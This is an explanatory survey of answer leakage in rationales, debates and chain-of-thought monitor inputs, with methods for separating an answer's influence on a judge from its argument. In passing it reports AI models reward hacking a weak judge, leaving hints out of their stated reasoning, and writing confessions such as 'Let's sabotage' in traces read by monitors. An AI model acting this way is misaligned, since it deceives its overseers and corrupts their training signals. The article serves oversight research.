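# Answer leakage in rationales, debate transcripts and monitor inputs

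## What answer leakage is and when it is a problem

Language models now answer questions that many of the people who rely on them could not answer unaided. Whoever decides whether to accept an answer usually relies on a text that comes with it, such as a worked solution, a short explanation, a record of a model's reasoning, or a debate between two models. A text that supports a conclusion in this way is a justification, and the person or model that reads it and gives a verdict is the judge. The judge typically knows less than whoever wrote the justification. This creates the problem known as scalable oversight. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) ask how anyone can give useful feedback on tasks that people find hard to evaluate.

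A justification may help such a judge through its argument, by pointing to evidence or laying out a step that the judge can check. It may also help merely by revealing the author's conclusion, because a judge who has reason to think the author competent will often do well to accept it. Answer leakage is this second kind of help, which comes from stating or signalling the conclusion and doesn't depend on the quality of the argument. The verdicts can be identical in both cases, so a record of verdicts isn't enough to distinguish them.

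### Where judges meet justifications

A rationale is a short explanation, in ordinary language, of why an answer holds. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) distinguish between models that write the explanation using only the question and models that already have an answer and write an explanation to fit it. They judge the explanations by simulatability, which is how well an observer (the simulator) can predict the model's output from the material it is given, on the view that an explanation of a model's behaviour should let the reader anticipate that behaviour.

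In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) describe a chain-of-thought monitor as an automated system that reads the text a reasoning model writes before its final answer or action, along with other relevant information, and flags suspicious interactions. The developer can then block these, replace them with safer actions or review them. They expect monitoring to work because a model needs the written text as working memory on hard tasks and tends to think out loud on easier ones. They do not treat the text as a complete record of the model's reasoning.

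In consultancy, one expert argues for one answer before a judge, with no opponent. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges about science fiction stories they had not read, and made the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. They meant this as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training a model on people's ratings. If the raters cannot tell true from false, training favours whatever sounds true. In open consultancy, a milder version, the consultant argues for the answer it would itself choose. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested both versions with language models in every role.

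*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) originally proposed debate as a contest in which two agents state their answers to a question and take turns making short statements, after which a human judge picks a winner. One agent's win is the other's loss. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, until Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The judge learns this relevant fact because Alice had a motive to find it. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which the paper presents as an empirical matter that may hold in some settings and fail in others. Later protocols relax the requirement that the agents oppose each other. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses a proposer-critic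 debate, in which a proposer generates and defends an answer and a critic is free to agree or disagree with it.

A critique is a text that points out flaws in an answer. Saunders and colleagues trained models to write critiques and, as a separate task, to judge only whether an answer contains any flaw. This separation is important for leakage. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic for computer code that attaches its comments to quoted passages. It caught more deliberately inserted bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported some that did not exist, which could mislead a person into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided.

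Oversight researchers score all of these arrangements mainly by the judge's accuracy, because the long-run purpose is training. If developers reward a model according to a judge's verdicts, the model also learns from the judge's mistakes. Kenton and colleagues therefore treat accuracy, in experiments without training, as a proxy for how good a training signal the protocol would supply. Elasky and colleagues point out that endorsing a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. However, accuracy measures only the verdicts, so a judge can be accurate without having followed the argument at all.

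### Three routes

In a stated leak, the plainest kind, the conclusion appears in the text, verbatim or in paraphrase. One question Hase and colleagues used asks what marathon runners who have pushed themselves too hard might be prone to, with the options "passing out", "death" and "exhaustion". A model explained its choice by saying that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted. A simulator can recover the choice from that explanation without reading the question. *RORA* (2024), a paper on scoring rationales, points out that if the score measures how well a rationale lets a reader predict the label, a bad rationale can score very high by repeating the label.

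In a signalled leak, no sentence states the conclusion, but the reader can guess it from confidence, length, tone or a telling concession. The cue can also come from outside the text. Michael and colleagues noticed that the debater with the false answer often took longer to write a speech, so their software withheld both speeches until both debaters had finished. Otherwise, a judge might have beaten chance by timing the debaters. Signalled leaks are harder to deal with than stated ones because deleting the answer from a text leaves cues such as length and tone in place.

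In the remaining route, researchers sometimes give the judge a reference answer, which comes from outside the justification and is presented as correct. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, asked monitors to find the first false step in solutions to hard physics problems, and in some conditions supplied the final answer, labelled "known correct". Although the solution itself leaks nothing, the effect on the experiment is much the same, because a monitor can compare the last line with the reference and raise an alarm at any mismatch without reading the derivation.

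A judge that isn't given a reference may still use one. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes a test in which a judge model had to spot faulty answers without the source material. When the researchers also removed the question, the judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on sound answers and on faulty ones) rose by 0.145, though they had expected it to do worse. The judge flagged 54% of the correct answers as faulty when it saw the question, and 20% when it saw only the answer. The researchers think the question prompted the judge to form its own belief about the answer, which it then used as the reference.

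### Unfaithfulness and contamination are different problems

Leakage is separate from faithfulness, though the two are easily confused. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the standard definitions: an explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. Leakage depends on what a reader can learn about the answer from the text, so either can occur without the other. A chain of thought that records every step the model took and ends with "so the answer is B" is faithful but leaks the answer. An explanation is unfaithful but leaks nothing if it gives reasons that played no part in the model's choice and never hints at an option.

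*Lie to Me* (2026) reports a case of this ordinary sort of unfaithfulness. Researchers gave models hints and checked whether the models admitted to using them. By a keyword count, GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93.0% of its reasoning traces and in none of its answers. The answers stated their conclusions openly but left out an influence on the model. The size of such effects depends on how they are measured. Two classifiers in the same study put overall faithfulness at 69.7% and 82.6%. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) also distinguishes faithfulness from simple agreement between the reasoning and the output. The two disagree when, for example, a model plans a safe response and then produces a harmful one.

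Training-data contamination is a separate problem from answer leakage. It occurs when a model has already seen the test item in training, so its performance doesn't depend on what the experiment shows it. The stories that Michael and colleagues used are in the public domain, and GPT-4, which served as a debater in part of the study, had probably seen them. This did no harm, because debaters receive the whole story anyway. The judges were people, and in 91% of the debates they gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55% before reading any arguments, about what one would expect if they didn't know the answer. A language model acting as judge could recall the plot from training. Testing the judge on the question alone reveals contamination but not leakage, because leakage comes from the justification.

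### What the judge has to predict

Which conclusion counts as leaked depends on what the experimenter asks the judge to do. A judge acting as a simulator predicts the model's output, so the leaked conclusion is that output, whether or not it is correct. If the model picks a wrong option and its explanation names that option, the simulator can answer correctly by repeating it.

In consultancy, most debates and most critiques, the judge has to predict the truth, so naming an answer doesn't settle the question unless the judge has some reason to believe whoever names it. The leak in these cases is the writer's endorsement, such as a consultant's insistence that the answer is correct or a critic's flat statement that it is wrong. In a debate with assigned sides, both speakers insist that their own answer is correct, so their endorsements cancel out unless something about the speeches reveals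 which side is honest.

A monitor has to predict whether a model misbehaved, so the leaked conclusion here is an admission of misbehaviour. Korbak and colleagues quote reasoning traces that contain phrases such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage". These are technically stated leaks, but no one who runs a monitor would want them removed, since a confession is about the best evidence a monitor can get. However, if most traces of misbehaviour in an experiment contain a confession, a high detection rate is little evidence that the monitor could infer misbehaviour from reasoning that never mentions it.

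The final answer can also reveal what a monitor is supposed to infer from the reasoning. Current monitorability tests often plant an influence, such as a hint attached to an exam question. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes changing the agent's input, measuring whether its behaviour responds, and then testing whether a monitor can infer the change in reasoning. A monitor that sees the final answer could check whether it matches the hint. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses tests from the same collection but shows the monitor only the chain of thought and the task context, not the final answer. This removes the easiest comparison, though the reasoning may also contain the answer.

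### Why leakage is often harmless

A leak does not make an explanation bad, as Hase and colleagues say even though they built a metric to discount leakage. They note that human explanations leak more often than not. For example, it is difficult to explain why runners are exhausted without mentioning exhaustion. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) supports this point by comparing two collections of rationales for the same 120 commonsense questions. Annotators found useful background knowledge in 85.8% of the rationales from one collection and 30.0% from the other. Rationales in both collections gave away the correct answer, so leakage did not indicate which ones were useful.

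A stronger argument is that a capable model's answer is evidence about the truth, and a weaker judge who ignored it would lose useful information. In one pairing that Elasky and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve 62.5% of a set of abstract logic puzzles by itself, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve 12.5%. If the judge accepted every answer from a source that accurate, it would be right five times as often as it would be alone. A reference answer can also be useful evidence. Yeadon and colleagues grant that a monitor may reasonably depend on a reliable certificate, because a wrong final answer shows that something has gone wrong, even if it doesn't show where.

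A judge that always accepts the source's answer also accepts every wrong one, so its false acceptance rate (the share of wrong answers it accepts) is 100%. Deferring to the source can be sensible for someone who needs an answer today, but it can't catch the source's errors, which is most of what oversight is for.

### When it misleads

Leakage is a problem when the method will be used on answers that are wrong or that training has shaped to please the judge. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that in open consultancy, weak judges were about equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. Averaged over questions, such a judge appears as accurate as its consultant, but training on its verdicts amplifies the consultant's errors.

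Training makes this worse because the answer stops being independent evidence. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems against a weaker judge that ruled on whether the final answer was correct. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the model's accuracy fell, because the model was learning which wrong solutions the judge would accept. Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts informative for much longer. But in early runs without a word limit, critics won almost every time by writing at length, since the judge favoured long critiques whether or not they were correct.

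A fluent argument for a wrong answer can mislead a judge even when the judge is shown the answer either way. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 14 models an image, a question and a proposed answer, and varied only the accompanying explanation. A plain justification lowered the rejection rate from 42.4% to 29.7% for wrong answers and from 23.3% to 12.6% for right ones. On average, the judges became more likely to accept answers, with no clear change in their ability to tell right from wrong. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so accuracy alone would have hidden this effect. Generic filler in place of the explanation did not make the judges more likely to accept answers, so they were responding to the specific argument but not checking it well enough against the image.

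Even when the leaked answer is trustworthy, leakage is also misleading if a study claims that the judge checked the argument. One physics problem in the work of Yeadon and colleagues asks, among other things, whether a mute on a violin's bridge moves a certain resonance frequency up or down. The model argued that an amplitude decreases, and answered "down". The answer is correct, because the mute's added mass also lowers the frequency, but the argument is about the wrong quantity. A solution with a correct final answer and an error in its reasoning is a critical trace. A reader who checks only conclusions will accept it, even with the correct answer to compare against. The same confusion would produce a wrong answer in a problem where the amplitude falls and the frequency rises.

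## Choosing comparisons that separate the answer from the argument

Verdicts alone can't separate the effect of the answer from the effect of the argument, so a study has to vary what the judge sees. Researchers who build language tests faced a similar problem years earlier, and most controls used with justifications follow their solution.

### Partial-input baselines

In natural language inference, a system decides whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The hypothesis alone shouldn't be enough to determine the label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone. On SNLI, a large and popular dataset, it was right 69.0% of the time, against 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. It beat that baseline on six of ten datasets,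 and on one of them it beat the best published result. SNLI is especially vulnerable because crowdworkers were asked to write a hypothesis for each label, and some words became associated with particular labels.

A partial-input baseline is a test that withholds part of the input. The answer-only arm applies this idea to oversight by showing the judge the question and the proposed answer without the argument. If the judge does equally well in this arm, its score when it also sees the argument is not evidence that the argument helped.

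A high score on a partial-input baseline shows that a system could ignore the rest of the input, but not that it does, as *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) argues. A low score doesn't rule out shortcuts. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) gives SNLI examples that a model gets wrong from the hypothesis alone but gets right once it also sees the last noun of the premise, such as "camera", which is too little to understand the premise. Similarly, a judge that fails without the justification may need only one telling phrase from it to succeed.

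### What to show the judge

Six conditions cover most of what a study needs.

| The judge sees | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| Question only | What the judge knows or can work out unaided |
| Question and proposed answer (the answer-only arm) | What the judge can do once it has an answer to inspect |
| Question and an adviser's bare verdict | How much weight the judge gives an endorsement without reasons |
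| Question, answer and justification | The effect of answer, endorsement and argument together |
| Justification without the question | How far the text by itself gives away the conclusion |
| Question, wrong answer and a justification for it | How often an argument persuades the judge of something false |

A proposed answer is easy to confuse with an adviser's verdict, but it can give the judge something new to check. If the question is an equation and the proposed answer is 42, the judge can substitute 42 and see whether it works. When an adviser picks B on a multiple-choice question, B was already on the list, so the judge has nothing new to check and any gain comes from trusting the adviser. The same is true when a critic says a solution is wrong without explaining why.

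Hiding the question tests whether the text gives the answer away, but it also changes the task. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) includes an example in which the question asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the options are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The rationale says that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time. Without the question, a model has to guess which option best fits that sentence. A poor score may mean only that the rationale was written to be read alongside the question.

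A justification for a wrong answer needs a control: the same wrong answer with no justification. Without it, we can't tell whether the justification persuaded the judge or the answer already looked plausible. Cai and colleagues included this control in their image experiment, so they could attribute the extra acceptances to the explanation.

If the same judge sees the material in stages, being asked to reconsider may change its verdict even if the new material doesn't. Yeadon and colleagues measured this effect separately by showing monitors their earlier verdicts and asking them to reconsider without any new information.

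### Splitting the gain

Let S(Q) be the judge's score on the question alone, S(Q, A) its score once it also sees the proposed answer, and S(Q, A, J) its score once it sees the justification as well. The total lift then splits exactly:

S(Q, A, J) − S(Q) = [S(Q, A) − S(Q)] + [S(Q, A, J) − S(Q, A)]

**Total lift = answer lift + argument lift**

Suppose a judge answers two-option questions with an accuracy of 0.60 unaided, 0.78 when it sees an adviser's answer, and 0.80 when it also sees the adviser's justification. Seeing the answer raises accuracy by 0.18 (the answer lift), and adding the justification raises it by another 0.02 (the argument lift), so nine tenths of the total gain comes from the answer alone. Researchers who left out the answer-only condition would have only the 0.60 and the 0.80, and could easily attribute the whole gain to the justification.

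In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) asked 300 people to predict either whether someone's income was above a threshold or whether a defendant would reoffend. Some had no help, some saw an AI prediction, and some saw the prediction with a rule explaining it. On the income task, both groups that saw the prediction did significantly better than the group with no help, but they did not differ significantly from each other. On the reoffending task, none of the three groups differed significantly. If the researchers had left out the group that saw only the prediction, the income result would have looked like good evidence that explanations help.

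Research on the internals of neural networks uses the same subtraction. *Conditional probing* (2021) measures what a model's internal representation adds to a baseline input. It compares a predictor that receives both with one that receives the baseline and a string of zeros, which keeps the inputs the same size. An experiment on justifications could similarly use neutral filler to control for length, because extra text alone can affect a judge.

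The possible size of the argument lift depends on what information the judge already has. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) define an explanation's practical value as the change it causes in people's decisions. They also prove that an ideally rational decision-maker that already has a case and a model's prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed only from those two, because it would have extracted the same information anyway. Real judges aren't ideal, so a positive argument lift on a fully visible problem shows that the justification helped the judge use information it already had. In the story experiments of Michael and colleagues, the debaters could quote passages that the judge had not read. Even an ideal judge could gain from those passages, so the argument lift there includes the value of the new evidence.

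### A judge who simply defers

The 0.78 in the worked example could come from a judge who always accepts the adviser's answer, if the adviser is right 78% of the time. So the answer-only score doesn't show whether the judge inspected the answers or just adopted them.

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, describe a hypothetical protocol, OpenTrust, in which the adviser chooses an answer and the judge always believes the adviser. They point out that OpenTrust provides no oversight, yet current models are truthful enough for it to beat real oversight protocols on judge accuracy whenever the judge is weak and the adviser is strong. In their test on school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time.

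The agent score difference is a proposed measure of the incentive a protocol gives the adviser. It is the natural logarithm of the probability the judge assigns to the true answer when the adviser argues for it, minus the natural logarithm of the probability the judge assigns to the false answer when the adviser argues for that. If those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. A judge who believes everything assigns 1 in both cases, so the difference is zero and the adviser has no reason to prefer the truth.

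Selective deference is harder to spot because it can score higher than either the judge or the adviser alone. Suppose the judge in the worked example scores 0.60 because it can correctly answer 20 of every 100 questions without help and guesses on the other 80. If it answers those 20 itself and defers to the adviser on the rest, and the adviser is also right on 78% of those, it scores 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.78, or about 0.82. The judge can therefore beat the 0.80 it scored with the full justification without evaluating any arguments.

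Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, suspect that participants in a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues answered the questions they knew and deferred to a language model on the rest. In that experiment, people who could talk to the model did better than either people or the model alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that participants were less likely to answer factual exam questions correctly if the conversation went beyond one turn. This is only suggestive, since people may talk for longer about questions they find hard, but it fits the suspected strategy better than it fits successful cross-examination. For their own experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that laypeople would find difficult and that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time, which left less room for prior knowledge to inflate the result. They argue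 that an oversight protocol has to beat simple deference to the model.

### The split depends on the order

The decomposition adds the answer first and the argument second. Suppose the researchers also show the judge a justification with every trace of the answer removed, and the judge scores 0.70. If the argument is added first, it accounts for 0.10 of the 0.20 gain, so its share rises from a tenth to a half. The share changes because on some questions either the answer or the argument alone would have been enough, and the decomposition credits the gain on those questions to whichever it adds first.

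Wiegreffe and colleagues trained models to answer three-option commonsense questions given the question, a human-written rationale, or both. Accuracy was 90.4% with both, 21.3 points lower with the question alone, and only 5.6 points lower with the rationale alone. Adding the rationale to the question therefore makes the rationale look very useful, while adding them in the opposite order makes the question look nearly redundant.

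The standard remedy in other fields is the Shapley value, an idea from game theory that averages each input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be changed. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) recommends it for financial forecasts, because changing inputs one by one accounts for the whole difference between two forecasts but credits each input differently depending on the order. The worked example has two orders, so the answer gets (0.18 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.14 and the argument gets (0.02 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.06. *Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions* (2023) justifies averaging mathematically on the grounds that, in theory, no order is better than any other.

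In oversight, however, there is usually a reason to prefer one order. A judge deciding whether to accept an answer will see that answer in any case, and the practical question is whether a justification is worth adding, so the natural order is answer first. The reverse order suits other questions, such as whether a rationale contains enough to reach the answer independently. It also requires a justification that doesn't reveal its conclusion, which is hard to produce. A study that reports a split should say which order it used. The average of the two orders is most useful when neither matches a real decision.

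### Answering is a different task from grading

The worked example used two-option questions because rejecting one option means choosing the other, so a judge that answers and a judge that grades can be scored on the same scale. With open questions, the two scores aren't comparable. A judge that can't solve any of the problems in a set scores zero when it has to answer them, but if 78% of the proposed answers are right, it can score 0.78 as a grader by accepting everything. Subtracting the first score from the second would give an "answer lift" of 0.78 that doesn't reflect any insight.

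Even with full effort on both tasks, a judge will usually grade an answer more accurately than it can produce one. Elasky and colleagues report that models that solved 60% to 74% of problems were right 76% to 91% of the time when verifying a solution. They use direct answering to measure task difficulty, and their baseline for grading is a judge that sees the answer but none of the speeches. A study without this baseline should at least report the score of the best fixed verdict, such as always accepting.

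Direct answering is also a weak baseline when the judge lacks information. In a reading task, a judge who hasn't seen the text will do better with almost any protocol that quotes from it. Researchers have often used consultancy with assigned answers as the baseline instead. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object that debate then wins merely because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, and hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong one. Debate's advantage over this baseline is real, but it is weak evidence of how debate compares with an adviser who chooses its own answer.

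### Which score to report

So far every score has been accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right. Accuracy doesn't distinguish between accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one. Suppose the adviser in the worked example answers 100 questions, 78 of them correctly, and the judge rules on each answer. The table shows one possible set of verdicts, alongside those of a judge who accepts every answer.

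| | Accepts everything | Sees the answer only | Sees answer and justification |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right answers accepted | 78 | 66 | 74 |
| Right answers rejected | 0 | 12 | 4 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 22 | 10 | 16 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| Accuracy | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| False acceptance rate | 100% | 45% | 73% |

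The calculations for the judge who sees only the answer go as follows.

- **False acceptance rate** is 10 of the 22 wrong answers, or 45%.
- **Balanced accuracy** averages the judge's accuracy on right answers (66/78) and on wrong ones (12/22), which gives 0.70. Chance is 0.50, and so is accepting everything.
- **Macro-F1** is the average of two F1 scores, one for each kind of answer. An F1 score is twice the number of correct verdicts on that kind, divided by the same figure plus all the incorrect verdicts of either sort. For right answers it is 132 / (132 + 10 + 12) = 0.86, for wrong answers 24 / (24 + 10 + 12) = 0.52, and the average is 0.69.

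In this example, the justification raises accuracy by 0.02 but makes the judge much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge accepts eight more right answers and six more wrong ones, and accuracy still rises because right answers are far more common.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from a model that was right on 75% of the cars. One group saw only the overall advice. Another also saw explanations and the model's separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications. The second group was more accurate (66.9% against 61.8%), but it accepted more of the wrong advice (64.6% against 56.2%) as well as more of the right advice (77.4% against 67.8%). Balanced accuracy works out almost the same, at 56.4% for the second group and 55.8% for the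 first. Both groups' average accuracy was below the 75% that a person could expect from always agreeing. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the fuller display made people agree more often without helping them tell good advice from bad. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) had raised the same doubt about earlier studies in which explanations seemed to improve decisions.

Balanced accuracy is the best single number for most of these comparisons because, unlike macro-F1, it doesn't depend on the mix of right and wrong answers. If the judge in the last column accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, but half the answers were wrong, its macro-F1 would fall from 0.63 to 0.56 while its balanced accuracy stayed at 0.61. This matters less when every condition uses the same answers, as in the experiments of Elasky and colleagues, who chose macro-F1 so that a judge couldn't score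 well by defaulting to one verdict. The false acceptance rate should be reported with either measure, because both measures treat the two kinds of error alike even though they affect training differently.

In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) give a further reason for their preference, based on how a judge compares two models. Youden's J is the share of right answers a judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts, which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. The gap between the judge's acceptance rates for two models is the real gap in their accuracy multiplied by J. The judge who saw only the answers has a J of 0.39, so if one model is right 10 percentage points more often than another, the judge will accept its answers only 3.9 points more often. With the justification, this falls to 2.2 points. A judge who accepts everything has a J of zero and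 gives a model that is always wrong the same reward as one that is always right.

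## Scoring written rationales while discounting the restated answer

An answer-only arm is easy to build when the judge receives the answer and the argument separately. A written rationale usually contains both, often in the same sentence, so a study can't simply show one without the other. Between 2020 and 2024, natural language processing researchers developed four metrics for scoring written rationales. All four are based on how much better a model predicts a label with the rationale than without it. The simplest doesn't adjust for a restated answer, while the other three each adjust for it in a different way.

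Much of the evidence comes from two collections of explanations written by crowdworkers. CoS-E contains explanations of the answers to multiple-choice commonsense questions, which have three options in its first version and five in a later one. e-SNLI contains explanations of the labels in SNLI, an inference dataset in which many labels can be predicted from the hypothesis alone.

### Rationale Quality

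Wiegreffe and colleagues train one model to answer from the question and the rationale, and another to answer from the question alone. Rationale Quality is the difference in their accuracy, where S is the share of correct answers, Q the question and R the rationale:

**Rationale Quality = S(Q, R) − S(Q)**

Human rationales score 21.3 points on the three-option version of CoS-E (the gain reported in the previous section), 19.1 on the five-option version, and 7.8 on e-SNLI. The e-SNLI score is low partly because the model that sees no rationale is already right about 91% of the time, which leaves little to gain. One of the researchers scored 60 examples from e-SNLI and 60 from five-option CoS-E by hand, and agreed with the automatic score on 82.5% of them.

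R may contain the answer, so this difference is the total lift from the previous section, which includes both answer lift and argument lift. A rationale that only restates the answer can therefore outscore one that lists relevant facts and leaves the reader to combine them.

Because the score uses correct labels, a low score can also mean that the model being explained made mistakes, not just that its explanations were poor. A persuasive rationale for a wrong answer will lead the predictor away from the right one. When a model wrote rationales alongside its own answers on three-option CoS-E, some of the answers were wrong, and the rationales scored −6.2 points, meaning that the predictor did better without them.

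### Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability

Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability (LAS), the metric of Hase and colleagues, avoids that ambiguity because its simulator predicts the model's output, right or wrong. The simulator makes three predictions for each item: one from the question and the rationale, one from the question alone and one from the rationale alone. Let c be 1 when a prediction matches the model's output and 0 when it doesn't. For item i:

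- the gain is gᵢ = cᵢ(Q, R) − cᵢ(Q), which is −1, 0 or 1
- the leakage indicator is kᵢ = cᵢ(R), so a rationale counts as leaking if the simulator recovers the output from it without the question

LAS₁ is the average gain over the leaking items, LAS₀ is the average gain over the others, and the score gives each group the same weight:

**LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) / 2**

Suppose that 90 of 100 rationales leak and bring an average gain of 0.30, while the other 10 bring an average gain of −0.10. The raw gain is (90 × 0.30 − 10 × 0.10) / 100 = 0.26, but LAS is only (0.30 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.10. LAS is lower because it gives the two groups equal weight, and the rationales that don't leak mislead the simulator on average.

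One small language model, the simulator, makes all three predictions. Hase and colleagues randomly hid either the question or the rationale from it during training. Without this step, the simulator relied so heavily on rationales that it did worse when given only the question than a model trained only on questions, which would have inflated every gain.

Adjusting for leakage can reverse a ranking. One of the models they tested both answered the commonsense questions and explained its answers. Its explanations let the simulator predict 92.3% of its outputs, compared with 90.1% for human explanations of human answers. But the human explanations had a LAS of 14.7 points, while the model's explanations scored −1.3. They also trained models to write explanations that help the simulator, with a penalty for leaking. For the same model, this reduced the leakage rate from 85.6% to 75.2% and LAS rose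 to 3.1, though the rise in LAS was not statistically significant.

### How often human explanations leak

Human explanations leak the answer about 85% of the time in CoS-E and about 97% in e-SNLI, as estimated with the simulator. Wiegreffe and colleagues trained a separate model to answer from human rationales alone, and its accuracy was close to those figures, at 84.8% and 97.7%. On the five-option version of CoS-E, accuracy fell to 68.6%. The extra options make guessing harder, and about a fifth of the explanations in that version come from a small set of duplicates unrelated to the question.

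These figures overstate leakage somewhat, because a simulator can also guess correctly. If it picks at random among three options whenever the explanation doesn't help, an observed rate of 85% means that about 78% of explanations leak the output, and 97% means about 96%. A weak simulator causes the opposite error by missing real leaks. When three of the researchers did the simulator's task themselves on 600 items, they recovered the output from 87 explanations that the model had classed as non-leaking, and failed on 45 that it had classed as leaking.

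The wording of e-SNLI explanations accounts for much of the dataset's leakage rate. Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, point out that explanations of the form "A is a B" tend to accompany entailment, while "A is not a B" tends to accompany contradiction. Neutral pairs often come with explanations like "child does not imply daughter". None of these sentences names the label, but a reader who has learned the pattern can infer it from the sentence's form. Annotators were also instructed to write self-contained explanations, which makes the label easier to recover without the question.

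### Where LAS breaks down

When nearly all items leak, half of the score depends on a handful of items. In the worked example, changing the gain on one non-leaking item by 1 moves LAS by 0.05, while the same change on a leaking item moves it by less than 0.006. The published scores show this instability. On SNLI, human explanations scored 4.3 points, and retraining all the models with new random seeds gave 1.7 and 5.3. With RoBERTa-Large instead of T5-Base as the simulator, the score was −1.1 ± 2.7, so a researcher using that simulator could not have said whether human explanations help.

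The score is undefined if every rationale leaks, because the non-leaking group is then empty. Researchers can replace the two groups with many levels of leakage, using the simulator's probabilities instead of whether its answers are right or wrong. Hase and colleagues tried between 2 and 100 levels, and the scores typically moved by less than a point. Using more levels helps when leakage varies from item to item, but it can't provide comparisons that are missing from the data.

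Averaging the groups also doesn't remove leakage from the leaking group, where a bare restatement of the answer still gets credit for any gain it brings. Sia and colleagues tested this by generating explanations from incomplete inputs. Explanations that a model wrote from the label alone scored 0.068, while those written from the premise, hypothesis and label scored 0.047. Explanations written without seeing the problem can't contain much reasoning about it, so a sound metric should have scored them lower.

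### Good reasoning can look like a leak

A more basic objection is that the test for leakage shows only that the answer can be recovered from the rationale, not whether the rationale repeats the answer or proves it. Take the question "Is 8,633 prime?" with the rationale "89 × 97 = 8,633". The rationale gives the argument one would want and never says that the number isn't prime. But anyone who sees it next to the options "prime" and "not prime" will choose correctly without reading the question, so LAS puts it in the same group as "the number is not prime".

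Improving a rationale can lower LAS, although Hase and colleagues can reply that the metric doesn't penalize leaking as such, since leaking rationales still contribute their gains. In the worked example, suppose that one of the 10 non-leaking rationales helps the simulator, two mislead it and seven make no difference. The writer of the helpful one then adds the missing step, so that the answer follows from the text alone. The simulator's predictions with the question in view don't change, so the raw gain stays at 0.26. But the improved rationale moves to the leaking group, the average gain for the remaining nine falls to −0.22, and LAS falls from 0.10 to 0.04.

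Several recent studies count only stated answers as leaks. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026), which examines how one model's reasoning helps another, records a leak at the earliest point where the complete correct answer appears. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) uses a language model to check hints for mathematics problems. The model receives the correct answer and looks for that value or an equivalent expression. Its instructions exempt methods, reformulations and partial set-ups, and forbid solving the problem. Under this rule, "89 × 97 = 8,633" doesn't leak. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) instead scores explicitness, which is whether any step announces a conclusion, separately from sufficiency, which is whether the text contains enough to answer without the question.

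The narrower rule misses signalled leaks, since a confident tone or a telltale sentence pattern doesn't state the answer. Detectors also make mistakes with stated answers. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) compared its detectors with hand labels and found F1 scores of 0.82 on mathematics problems, 0.75 on science questions and 0.70 on law-school admission questions. When the detectors found the answer in the part of a reasoning trace shown to another model, the trace got no credit for helping that model. Cancelling the credit is milder than deleting the answer from the trace, but on the science questions it still moved six of the twelve models by three or more places in the ranking, so what counts as a leak can matter a good deal.

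### Information that a limited reader can use

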